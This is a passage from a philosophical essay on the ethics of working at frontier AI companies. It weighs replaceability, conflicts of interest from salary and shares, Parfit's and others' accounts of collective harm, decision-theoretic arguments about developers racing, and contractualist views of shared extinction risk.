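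These beliefs are consistent. Suppose his work on Claude lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, while the help he gives Anthropic as a business raises it by 0.4 in a million. Joining then prevents 4,800 expected deaths, even if the total risk is 20% and he wishes nobody were building the technology. If the help to Anthropic instead raises the risk by 1.6 in a million, joining causes 4,800 expected deaths. Nearly all of the 20% risk exists whether or not he joins, so it doesn't determine whether joining does more good than harm. Carlsmith gives no figures for the two small effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them.

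One reader complained that the post amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the arguments were. The first reader's harder objection was that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty to stop the race. Carlsmith agrees that his alternatives are a large source of uncertainty, but he chose not to explain his thinking about them.

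Several readers asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith thinks such a time may come and wishes he were more confident that the company would then drop out, but he does not say what conditions would require it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what stopping would achieve, such as whether other companies or governments would respond. This test judges a whole company by the difference it makes, so a company that expects its rivals not to respond would seldom find a reason to stop.

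Like Carlsmith, other people work for AI companies while considering the industry reckless. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Jacob Coxon resigned, key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

### How easily companies can replace researchers

In its early years, 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that MacAskill helped to found, sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It took much of this back in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised for oversimplifying the idea. Employers often say they struggle to find good people, so a skilled job may stay empty if the best candidate turns it down. And even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the rest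 is still a large harm. The charity also made a moral objection, much like Williams's, that you shouldn't shoot someone just because a hitman is about to.

High salaries at AI companies are evidence that their researchers are hard to replace. OpenAI would have little reason to make the large stock awards mentioned earlier if plenty of equally good people would do the same work for less. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), a guide by the charity 80,000 Hours, also treats high pay and fast hiring as signs that these companies are short of talent. It adds that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful.

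An anonymous adviser quoted in the guide is less worried. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only one part in 6,000 to the field. The adviser thinks that what the researcher learned, and the influence she might gain, could help safety by much more than that.

But even one part in 6,000 matters here. If she speeds up the field in proportion, a year of her work brings superintelligence forward by about an hour and a half. Suppose, as in the earlier timing model, that the risk starts at 20% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year. Losing an hour and a half of that research adds about 27,000 expected deaths, while having superintelligence that much sooner might at best prevent about 10,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the field has grown since 2021 and an extra person usually adds less than the average.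 The adviser could still be right, because the researcher's later safety work would have to lower the risk by only about two chances in a million to make up for the difference.

A leading researcher may be much harder to replace. If she has an idea that speeds up the whole field by a month, the same assumptions give about 13 million expected deaths, against about 5 million prevented. Somebody else would have had the idea eventually, but the world still loses a month of safety research. The adviser accepted that the argument from small shares doesn't cover large laboratories or funders, so it can't support Carlsmith's judgement that Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm.

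### Whether safety jobs make AI safer

It is hard to know whether a safety job reduces risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It is widely regarded as a safety technique because it makes models behave more as people want, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

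The post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against every job at a leading AI company, including safety jobs. It argues that most safety work there helps the company keep building larger models, or gives it an excuse to, without solving the hardest problems. New employees are unlikely to change this from the inside, because senior staff guard the most important information and the most reckless company sets the pace.

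According to the post, a researcher who says "better me than the alternative" assumes that she is no better than her substitute at making AI more powerful, that she is better at making it safer, and that she has nothing more useful to do elsewhere. The first two assumptions are hard to be sure of together, because the same technical skill often helps with both. The post accepts that the first may be true but says the third is plainly mistaken, because many policymakers are privately worried and much of the American public supports regulation.

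Remmelt Ellen adds in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. The company gets these benefits even if the team's research is excellent. Managers can also move safety staff onto commercial work, and those who object may lose their jobs.

A reader replied that someone less skilled and less worried about safety would take the job instead, and that the company would go on advertising its concern for safety almost as effectively. Colleagues also influence each other, so if fewer employees worry about safety, the others will worry less too. In terms of the formula, the reader thinks the substitute would do less good, and that this justifies taking even jobs that make AI more powerful. Ellen thinks the substitute would do less harm, and would rather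 see such companies hire less talented and less respectable people.

Some safety jobs are easier to defend than others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the company is, but that the usefulness of working in its communications department depends on how responsible it is. Research that a company publishes is also easier to defend than research it keeps for its next product, although publishing it can also help other companies build more powerful models.

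### Salary, shares and colleagues

People who estimate the value of their own jobs have a reason to want a high answer. A reader on LessWrong asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic, arguing that someone who helps assess an AI shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Another reader put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, although Carlsmith's pay may be different.

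In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He pointed out that money can bias an employee's judgement, but can also give her a reason to act against her own sound judgement. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares, and a pause in development would halve their value. If she values humanity's survival at $100 million, ten times the standard figure for her own life, the pause is worth it to her only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points. Without the shares, she might support it for a much smaller reduction.

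Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to give money away, but he also mentioned security, his family and freedom later in his career. An Anthropic employee who had promised half of his shares to charity told other readers that their value hardly affected his decisions, and that his friends, his status and the pleasure of being an insider probably biased him more. Someone replied that people don't always notice what influences them. The promise doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since a donor also wants the shares to rise in value.

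Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, describes a bias that doesn't depend on money. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that employees who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more powerful, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. This is one former employee's account, but it shows how a company that had meant to hold back can justify each step of a race by saying that someone worse would do it.

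### Current career advice

80,000 Hours thinks some safety research, security and governance jobs at leading AI companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk. It advises against most other jobs there, including sales, fundraising and research that makes models more powerful, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is that people shouldn't take jobs that mainly bring very powerful AI closer, though it allows exceptions.

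It also warns about "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so good that people stay after they think they should leave. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company, avoid depending on the salary, and watch for changes that would make their role harmful. Ellen complained that many people who used the charity's job board would apply without seeing such warnings. A staff member at the charity replied that even jobs outside safety could be the best next step for some people.

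80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives more urgent advice to people who already work at these companies, telling them that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". It mentions OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led to new commitments. Its other two examples are former OpenAI employees. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote a widely read forecast called *AI 2027* after leaving.

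## The case for judging what researchers do together

If we judge the ten thousand researchers in the job example only by the difference each of them makes, nobody is responsible for most of the risk they create together. Some philosophers conclude that we should also judge what people do as a group.

### When everyone follows the same theory

In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by hurrying, but if both hurry, both end up worse off than if they had been careful. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls cases like this Each-We Dilemmas. He calls a theory about how to act collectively self-defeating if people who all follow it successfully are certain to do worse, by the theory's own standard, than if none of them had.

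Parfit showed that the special duties most of us think we have to our own children, clients or fellow citizens can create the same problem as self-interest. Suppose two governments each have one team of AI security experts, and each team understands the other country's systems better than its own. A team can save 1,000 people at home or 3,000 abroad. If neither government can influence the other, each does best for its own citizens by keeping its team at home. The teams then save 1,000 people in each country, but they would have saved 3,000 in each if the governments had swapped them.

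Real governments can talk and trade favours, so Parfit thought true dilemmas between two parties were rare. He doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was one, since each side could see what the other was building and respond. Secret research was a possible exception, because each side had to choose before learning the other's choice.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects on everyone, can't face an Each-We Dilemma, because they all have the same aim. If they produce the best possible outcome together, none of them could have improved it by acting differently. But even if each does the best thing possible given what the others do, the outcome can still be terrible.

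### Two papers and one disaster

Suppose Ana and Ben have each worked out how to remove the safeguards from a freely available AI model. If either publishes, criminals will use the method to kill 100 people. The criminals would learn nothing new from a second paper, but each paper would help other scientists save one life.

| Net deaths | Ben holds back | Ben publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana holds back | 0 | 99 |
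| Ana publishes | 99 | 98 |

If both publish, Ana can truthfully say that one more person would have died if she had held back, and Ben can say the same. Under act consequentialism, which compares the results of one person's options, each has acted rightly. Both would also have acted rightly if both had held back, so the theory permits either outcome, even though one leads to 98 more deaths than the other.

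Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who do the harm together are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently, which here means both Ana and Ben.

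Donald Regan proposed another solution in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). He argued that people should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the plan with the best results, given how the people who won't cooperate will behave. If Ana and Ben are willing, they should both hold back. If Ben is going to publish no matter what, Ana should publish too and save the extra life.

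In *Group Morality* (1987), Frank Jackson judged a group's act separately from the acts of its members. If both researchers publish, they do wrong as a pair because together they could have prevented the deaths, but each may still have acted rightly given what the other did. Similarly, the drivers on a busy road may all be going too fast, even though any one who slowed down alone would cause a crash.

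| | Ben is willing to cooperate | Ben will publish regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Ana should do whatever Ben in fact does | Ana should publish |
| Regan | Both should hold back | Ana should publish |
| Jackson | If both publish, the pair does wrong, but each may act rightly | Ana should publish, though the pair does wrong |

On all three views, Ana has no reason to hold back if Ben is certain to publish. Richard Yetter Chappell defends this verdict in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), where he blames the people determined to do harm, not the moral theory under which everyone else is excused from useless gestures. But by Parfit's test, Ana still seems to act wrongly even though her paper saves a life, because she and Ben are the smallest group who could have prevented the deaths.

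In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act changes nothing should count as part of the group that does the harm. She notes that Parfit later admitted that his rules for group membership left out the acts he wanted to condemn. Under the philosopher Christopher Kutz's clearer rule, people act together when each intends to contribute to a shared project. Colleagues who build a model together would count, but researchers at rival companies might not. Nefsky replies that people can share responsibility for a harm without having done wrong. If your friend spreads the picnic blanket over somebody's flowers while you fetch the drinks, you may owe the gardener an apology even though you did nothing wrong.

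Even if all ten thousand researchers in the job example had refused, outsiders would have taken about 99% of the jobs, provided there were enough of them. So even as a group, the ten thousand make only about 1% of the difference. To remove most of the risk, the outsiders would have to refuse too, and they haven't done anything yet. Judging researchers together therefore adds most to the case against them when AI companies are short of talent, because a mass refusal would then leave many jobs empty.

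### Mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit counts dividing the total effect equally and giving each person a share as the first of five mistakes in moral mathematics. Suppose it takes four people to rescue 100 trapped miners, and five are available. The fifth could instead save ten people elsewhere on her own. If all five go to the miners, her equal share is twenty lives, more than the ten she could save alone. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, so her joining them saves no one, and the ten people elsewhere die.

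A person's share of a group's success can also understate the difference she makes. If only four rescuers are available and all four are needed to save a hundred people, each has a share of 25 lives, but if one leaves to save fifty people elsewhere, the hundred die. A safety researcher choosing between two teams should likewise ask what each team would achieve without her, not divide its success by the number of people on it.

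The second mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts, as in the shooting. The other mistakes are to ignore small chances, small effects, and effects too small to notice, even when they add up across many people or many occasions. Suppose each critical part in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If the world's reactors contain a thousand such parts, we should expect a catastrophe about every three years, even though the risk from each part might seem too small to worry an engineer.

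The best-known example, Parfit's Harmless Torturers, concerns effects too small to notice. A thousand torturers each used to hurt one victim by turning up the current on a machine a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step, which no victim can feel. The victims suffer as much as before, but every torturer can claim that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks they act just as wrongly as before.

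Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay first published in 1975, makes a similar point. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every villager's bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager to be noticed. Under what Glover calls the principle of divisibility, each bandit is still responsible for a fraction of the harm.

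Glover applies this principle only to harms that come in degrees. In an election, by contrast, a candidate either wins or loses, and he thinks a vote that doesn't affect the result makes no difference to it at all. So the principle would apply when many researchers each make a company's safety checks slightly worse, but it wouldn't settle the case of Ana and Ben, where one paper is enough to do all the harm.

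The verdict is less clear when someone's tiny contribution never becomes part of a noticeable effect. Suppose only one torturer is at work, and he presses his button once while the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to think he acts wrongly, but says many people disagree. Glover leans the other way in a similar case, where one person leaves a heater on during a power shortage while everyone else saves electricity.

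### Whether a chance of making a difference is enough

Ana will rarely know for certain whether Ben will publish. If there is a 50% chance that he will, her publishing leads to an expected 49 additional deaths. She would have to be more than 99% sure that he will publish before her own publishing saved lives on average. So act consequentialism often gives her a good reason not to publish, without any appeal to what she and Ben do together.

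*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) uses this reasoning to defend consequentialism more generally. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers don't change how many chickens farmers raise and kill. But a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a one in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens, so on average her purchase adds one. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total sold, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If the shop sells 75 in a day, each customer could have prevented an order by staying away, but if it sells 67, no single customer could have.

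Kagan prefers this approach to group duties because a group's duty doesn't settle what each member should do, especially if her own duties conflict with it. He accepts that his argument fails when the customer knows how many other people will buy chickens. If she knows for certain that exactly 66 others will, her purchase does no harm.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that we often know enough to reject the calculation. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One extra customer therefore has almost no chance of affecting how many he prints. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that shops fail to sell, and that an individual's expected effect can therefore be far below the average.

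Suppose an AI company needs at least 100 researchers to go ahead with a project that would cause 10,000 expected deaths. One researcher's decision matters only if exactly 99 others join. In the first three rows below, her forecast of how many others will join follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10.

| How many others she expects to join | Chance that she tips the balance | Expected deaths she adds |
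|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 4% | 400 |
| About 120 | 0.4% | 44 |
| About 150 | 1 in 11 million | 0.001 |
| Anything from 0 to 199, all equally likely | 0.5% | 50 |

If exactly 100 people join, each person's equal share of the harm is 100 deaths. The researcher's expected effect could be four times that or almost nothing, depending on what she knows. So Budolfson is right that nobody can work out her effect just by counting the people involved. But buffers give her an excuse only if the company has plenty of researchers to spare, and they don't matter if each researcher adds a separate risk, as in the job example.

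Nefsky has broader doubts about expected value. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her point that an individual often has either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. That may be a good reason to ignore one's effect on a small local event, but not a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

She also disputes Kagan's claim that there is always a threshold. Kagan argues that a torture victim who reports no pain at the lowest setting and pain at the highest must change his answer somewhere in between, so at least one step must feel different from the one before. But someone who is unsure whether a faint tingle counts as pain might change his answer without feeling any difference. If so, some harms may have no threshold. This matters less for extinction than for pain, because people can't die by imperceptible degrees.

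Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives a different reason to act, that an act can help without making a difference as long as it makes progress towards the outcome and isn't superfluous. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nefsky's account would also be hard to apply to Ben's paper if Ana had already given criminals everything they needed.

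### When other people reason in the same way

A researcher who refuses dangerous work may persuade others to refuse. Glover's essay begins with a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons because someone else would do the work anyway. Glover thinks a principled refusal might slightly improve the moral climate in science. He also describes spirals, in which each person who joins or leaves makes others more likely to follow, as in a run on a currency. These are ordinary effects of a choice, so a researcher who judges her choice only by the difference it makes should count them.

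Two people's choices can be correlated even when neither person influences the other. Two copies of a computer program will give the same answer to the same question, even if they never communicate. If AI developers think alike, one developer's decision may be a good guide to what the others will do. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives that developer a reason to be careful.

Suppose there are ten developers. Each one that hurries gains 3 points but adds enough danger to take 1 point from each of the ten, including itself. The head of one company believes that five of the other developers reason exactly as she does and that the remaining four will hurry regardless.

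Under causal decision theory, she compares the effects of her options. Her choice has no effect on the other nine, so hurrying gains her 3 and loses her 1, a net gain of 2.

Under evidential decision theory, she compares what she should expect from each choice. If she hurries, she should expect all ten developers to hurry, which leaves her with 3 − 10 = −7. If she takes care, she should expect only the four reckless ones to hurry, which leaves her with −4, so she should take care.

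On a policy-based theory, she should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone who decides the same way she does followed it. The six like-minded developers get −7 each if their rule is to hurry and −4 each if it is to take care, so she should take care on this theory too.

The last two theories lead to different choices if she is the last of the six to decide and already knows that the other five took care. Her choice is no longer evidence about theirs, and hurrying would leave her with −2 instead of −4, so an evidential decision theorist would now hurry. But suppose the six had chosen a rule before they knew who would go last. If the rule were that the last developer hurries, she would get −2 and the other five would get −5, an average of −4.5. The average would be −4 if everyone took care, so under the policy-based theory she should still take care.

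| | All decide at once | She decides last, after five took care |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Hurry | Hurry |
| Evidential decision theory | Take care | Hurry |
| Policy-based decision theory | Take care | Take care |

Critics of the evidential approach say it confuses causing a good outcome with getting evidence of one. They point out that a developer would do better by hurrying, whatever the other five have decided. Defenders answer that developers who follow the evidential approach can expect to end up with −4, while those who reject it can expect −7.

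The correlation also has to be quite strong. If she isn't sure that the other five think as she does, evidential decision theory favours care only if each of them is at least 40 percentage points more likely to take care when she does than when she doesn't. Two companies with similar staff and worries might be that alike. But a developer who takes care because she has spent years studying decision theory is probably not very representative.

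Correlation could also weaken the excuse that someone else would take the job. Suppose a company has ten other suitable candidates, and each has a 37% chance of saying yes, so the chance that at least one accepts is 99%. If a researcher's own refusal is evidence that people like her have scruples, she might lower her estimate for each candidate to 10%. The chance that the company fills the job then falls to 65%. In the original job example, that raises the expected loss associated with her joining from $800 million to about $28 billion. A causal decision theorist would say she has learned something about the other candidates and should use that information whichever option she chooses.

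### Developers who would go ahead regardless

Carlsmith doesn't think the correlation argument means that Anthropic should shut down on its own. Some of the people racing to build AI, or likely to join the race, express beliefs and goals that suggest they would carry on even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their choices aren't correlated with those of a cautious developer, so her decision to stop isn't evidence that they will stop too. He mentions that some decision theories might instead have her follow the policy these people would adopt if they had better judgement, but he finds that less natural.

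He gives no estimate of how many such developers it would take to defeat the argument. In the example with ten developers, it takes seven. If seven hurry regardless, the other three get −7 each whether they all hurry or all take care, and with eight reckless developers, the other two would do better to hurry. More generally, if hurrying gains a developer *g* and costs each of *n* developers *c*, the argument for care fails once the reckless share reaches

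1 − *g*/(*nc*).

| Gain from hurrying | Reckless share that defeats the argument |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 9 | 10% |

These figures assume that each developer who hurries adds the same amount of danger. If one reckless developer can cause the whole disaster, as with Ana and Ben, a single such developer defeats the argument. Suppose everyone loses 10 if anybody hurries. Once one developer is certain to hurry, the other nine will lose 10 whatever they do, so they might as well hurry too and gain 3 each.

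AI is probably somewhere in between. A reckless developer with no rivals close behind might work more slowly, and the others could spend the extra time on safety. In the last example, the other nine would give up 3 by holding back, so they would do better to hold back if that cut everyone's loss from 10 to less than 7. Carlsmith's reply is therefore strongest if the first superintelligence would be about as dangerous whether one company or ten were trying to build it.

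Parfit's argument can justify restraint without any correlation between developers' choices. He proposed that parents should contribute to something that benefits all their children if enough others will contribute to leave every contributor's children better off than if nobody had. He extended this to other special duties, so it could apply to developers who feel responsible for their own staff or country. In the original ten-developer example, four developers are enough. If four take care and six hurry, the careful ones get −6, which is better than the −7 they would all get if everyone hurried. A developer would then need good reason to believe that three others will take care. A binding agreement or a reliable inspection would give her that reason, even if the others don't think as she does.

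## The case that a shared gamble needs more than a good average outcome

Multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill can make two very different projects look equally bad. Suppose one project gives each of the world's 8 billion people a separate 1% chance of dying. The number of deaths will almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million. A second project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of killing nobody. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both projects, but only the second could end human history.

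### What humanity loses and what families lose

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. He expects most people to think the opposite.

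The same reasoning makes the shared gamble far worse if future people count. Häggström's estimate of the future population implies that extinction would prevent more than a million future lives for each person now alive. The separate risks would leave about 7.9 billion survivors, who could have nearly as many descendants as the whole current population could.

If only existing people count, the shared gamble may be better than separate ones. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is one in four however they split up, but if they all fly together, none of them will have to grieve for the others. Similarly, if each of us knows 150 people and everyone faces a separate 1% risk of death, 78% of the survivors would grieve for at least one person they know. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger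 and Treich, 2016) contrasts Schelling's family with the American president and vice president, who travel separately so that one crash can't kill both. Each family has a reason to share its fate, but humanity as a whole is more like the presidency because somebody has to carry on.

Economists call a preference for the less spread-out risk "catastrophe aversion." Most people don't seem to have it. Of 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich collected, 13 showed the opposite preference, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. But most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about attitudes to extinction. The answers also depend on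 wording. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a choice about a disease in terms of deaths, 78% of people preferred the gamble, but when the same choice was described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain outcome.

A calculation can include an attitude to catastrophe by counting *d* deaths as *d*ᵞ units of harm. The shared gamble is then 100ᵞ⁻¹ times as bad as the separate risks. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the job example assume that γ is 1, which makes the two equally bad. If γ is 1.5, the shared gamble is ten times as bad. Rheinberger's study of road accidents estimated γ at 0.84, which would make the shared gamble only about half as bad, but we shouldn't extrapolate from a few road deaths a year to the end of humanity.

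### Equal chances and equal fates

Fairness complicates the comparison. Suppose a third project would certainly kill 80 million people whose names we already know.

| | Shared 1% risk | Separate 1% risks | 80 million known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Does everyone have the same chance beforehand? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does everyone have the same fate afterwards? | Yes | No | No |
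| Chance of extinction | 1% | Almost zero | Zero |

The shared gamble is the fairest of the three in both respects, and the only one that could plausibly cause extinction. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* gives a smaller example of the same conflict. Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village. If Ann is certain to die, the village still has Bob. Giving each an independent 50% risk would be fairer to Ann, but it would create a 25% chance that the village loses both.

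A concern for equal fates can count quite strongly in favour of the shared gamble. The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule that values an unequal distribution at the level of wellbeing that would be equally good if everyone had it. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the rule averages the square roots of people's wellbeing to give extra weight to the worst off. If it is certain that 1% of people will die, the average is 0.99, and squaring it gives an equivalent level of 0.98. The shared gamble has a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of 0, so it is worth 0.99. It therefore ranks higher under the rule, and would still do so if the alternative were the certain death of only 41 million people.

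That is a strange result for a rule meant to protect the worst off. It makes some sense if only existing people matter, because an outcome is unequal when some people die and the survivors are much better off. But if everyone dies, the equality doesn't benefit anyone.

### Complaints before and after the gamble

Many philosophers reject adding up small losses to different people. Suppose a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we added up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon avoided this conclusion with contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. On a common reading, we compare the strongest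 complaint that any one person has against each option, so the worker's pain outweighs any one viewer's annoyance, however many viewers there are.

Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging each person's prospects beforehand. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If we cared only about one child, we would choose the second vaccine for her. The same is true of every child, so Frick thinks we can justify the second vaccine to all of them, even though about a thousand will die.

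The opposing view considers the complaints of those who end up harmed. A child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg, so we should choose the first vaccine. According to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Scanlon once held this view, but an early version of Frick's paper helped change his mind.

Rüger disagrees with Frick. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes us choose whether he kills the one in the weakest box or slightly disfigures the other 25. If we can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that we should save her, since no one else would lose nearly as much. Suppose instead that the glass is opaque, so that each hostage is equally likely to be in that box. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a disfigured one 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain kills one hostage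 and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. On Frick's view, we should therefore let one hostage die to spare the others a fairly minor injury. Rüger doesn't see why that should become acceptable just because we can't tell who will die.

An AI project could raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and the project would add ten more but carries a 1% risk of killing each person immediately. Remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 49.5. (Bostrom's life-expectancy calculations have a similar form.) If we judge by each person's prospects beforehand, the project is in everyone's interest, whether people face the risk separately or all live or die together.

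On a view that considers the complaints of those who end up harmed, separate risks are unacceptable, because 80 million people would each lose 40 years so that others could gain ten. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) shows why this view is no stricter about the shared gamble.

Steuwer discusses several ways to stop a disaster that would each expose every one of 40 million Californians to a one-in-40-million risk of death. Under the alternative, a man in Florida would lose his leg. In one case, a giant roulette wheel kills exactly one Californian. In another, a separate gun points at each person, and there is a 63% chance that at least one gun fires. In the last, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing everybody in California. The expected number of deaths is one for each method.

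The roulette wheel is sure to leave someone with a complaint as serious as death, which outweighs a complaint about losing a leg. The gas will almost certainly have no victim, even when we judge it by what actually happens. Contractualists who count victims' complaints have to discount them when there may be no victims, or a remote chance of one death would matter as much as a certain death. But this discount leaves every Californian with at most a trivial complaint against the gas. Adding the complaints together would solve the problem, but the same method could justify leaving the worker in the transmitter room.

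In the AI example, the discounted complaint against the shared gamble is 1% of 40 years, or about five months. That is much less than the ten years each person would lose if the project stopped.

| What the judgement is based on | Separate 1% risks | Shared 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's prospects beforehand | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Complaints of those who end up harmed | Stop | Go ahead |
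| Total expected years for existing people | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Total expected years, including future people | Go ahead | Stop |

(The last row assumes that the project would not make the distant future much better or safer.) Only two of the approaches rule out a project here, and each rules out the one the other allows. Counting victims' complaints rules out the project that would leave 99% of people alive but allows the one that might kill everyone.

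Steuwer judges a gamble by each person's prospects beforehand, but he makes an exception for people who are already certain to lose. If the AI project were certain to kill the 1% of people with a particular gene, their objections would count in full, even if nobody knew who they were. The shared gamble has no such group, so his exception doesn't rule it out.

Contractualism, which forbids sacrificing one person for minor benefits to many, gives a worse result in the original job example. The researcher would lose $2 million by refusing the job, while each other person would lose only $10 if she took it. If we compare complaints one at a time, hers is by far the strongest, so the theory lets her endanger everyone for a salary, even though taking the job adds 8,000 expected deaths.

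*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) gives a case that suggests where this goes wrong. Eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them will die, while a hundred Texans face certain death, and we can help only one group. Most contractualists who judge prospects beforehand would save the Texans, and so would most who count victims' complaints. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives on average instead of a hundred. He thinks a small probability should make a claim against death weigh less, but shouldn't make it so trivial that we may ignore it. On this view, the 8 billion small claims against the researcher's job would add up, and she should refuse it.

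Frick instead accepts that his theory goes too far if it requires rescuing one trapped miner when the same money would prevent about twenty later deaths. He thinks other moral reasons, such as the total effect on people's wellbeing, should prevail in such cases. Those reasons would presumably rule out the job too. Rüger objects that contractualism doesn't add much if we can overrule it whenever we dislike its verdict. I think the job example supports him, because only the other reasons rule out the job.

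### Whether people must agree to the risk

Even if a gamble is in everyone's interest, the people who take it may have no right to take it for others. A surgeon can't operate on a competent adult without permission just because the operation would probably help. Researchers may risk their own lives for a discovery, but the rest of us haven't agreed to risk ours. Häggström makes this point with a taxi driver who, unlike the researchers, asks his passengers before he jumps the bridge.

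Taken literally, the objection would forbid too much. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and a project that needed permission from 8 billion people would never get it. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that moral principles that don't allow us to add up harms would "rule out all action" if we applied them to ordinary risky behaviour. So defenders of consent need to explain why driving is acceptable and a dangerous AI project may not be.

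The size of the risk is part of the answer. Francis cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. The researcher in the job example adds 8,000 expected deaths, about the number caused by 80 billion car trips. But size can't be the whole answer, because driving purely to frighten pedestrians would be wrong even if it were no more dangerous than driving to the shops.

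In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people who bear the risk from other people's cars also benefit from cars, and the same traffic laws apply to everyone.

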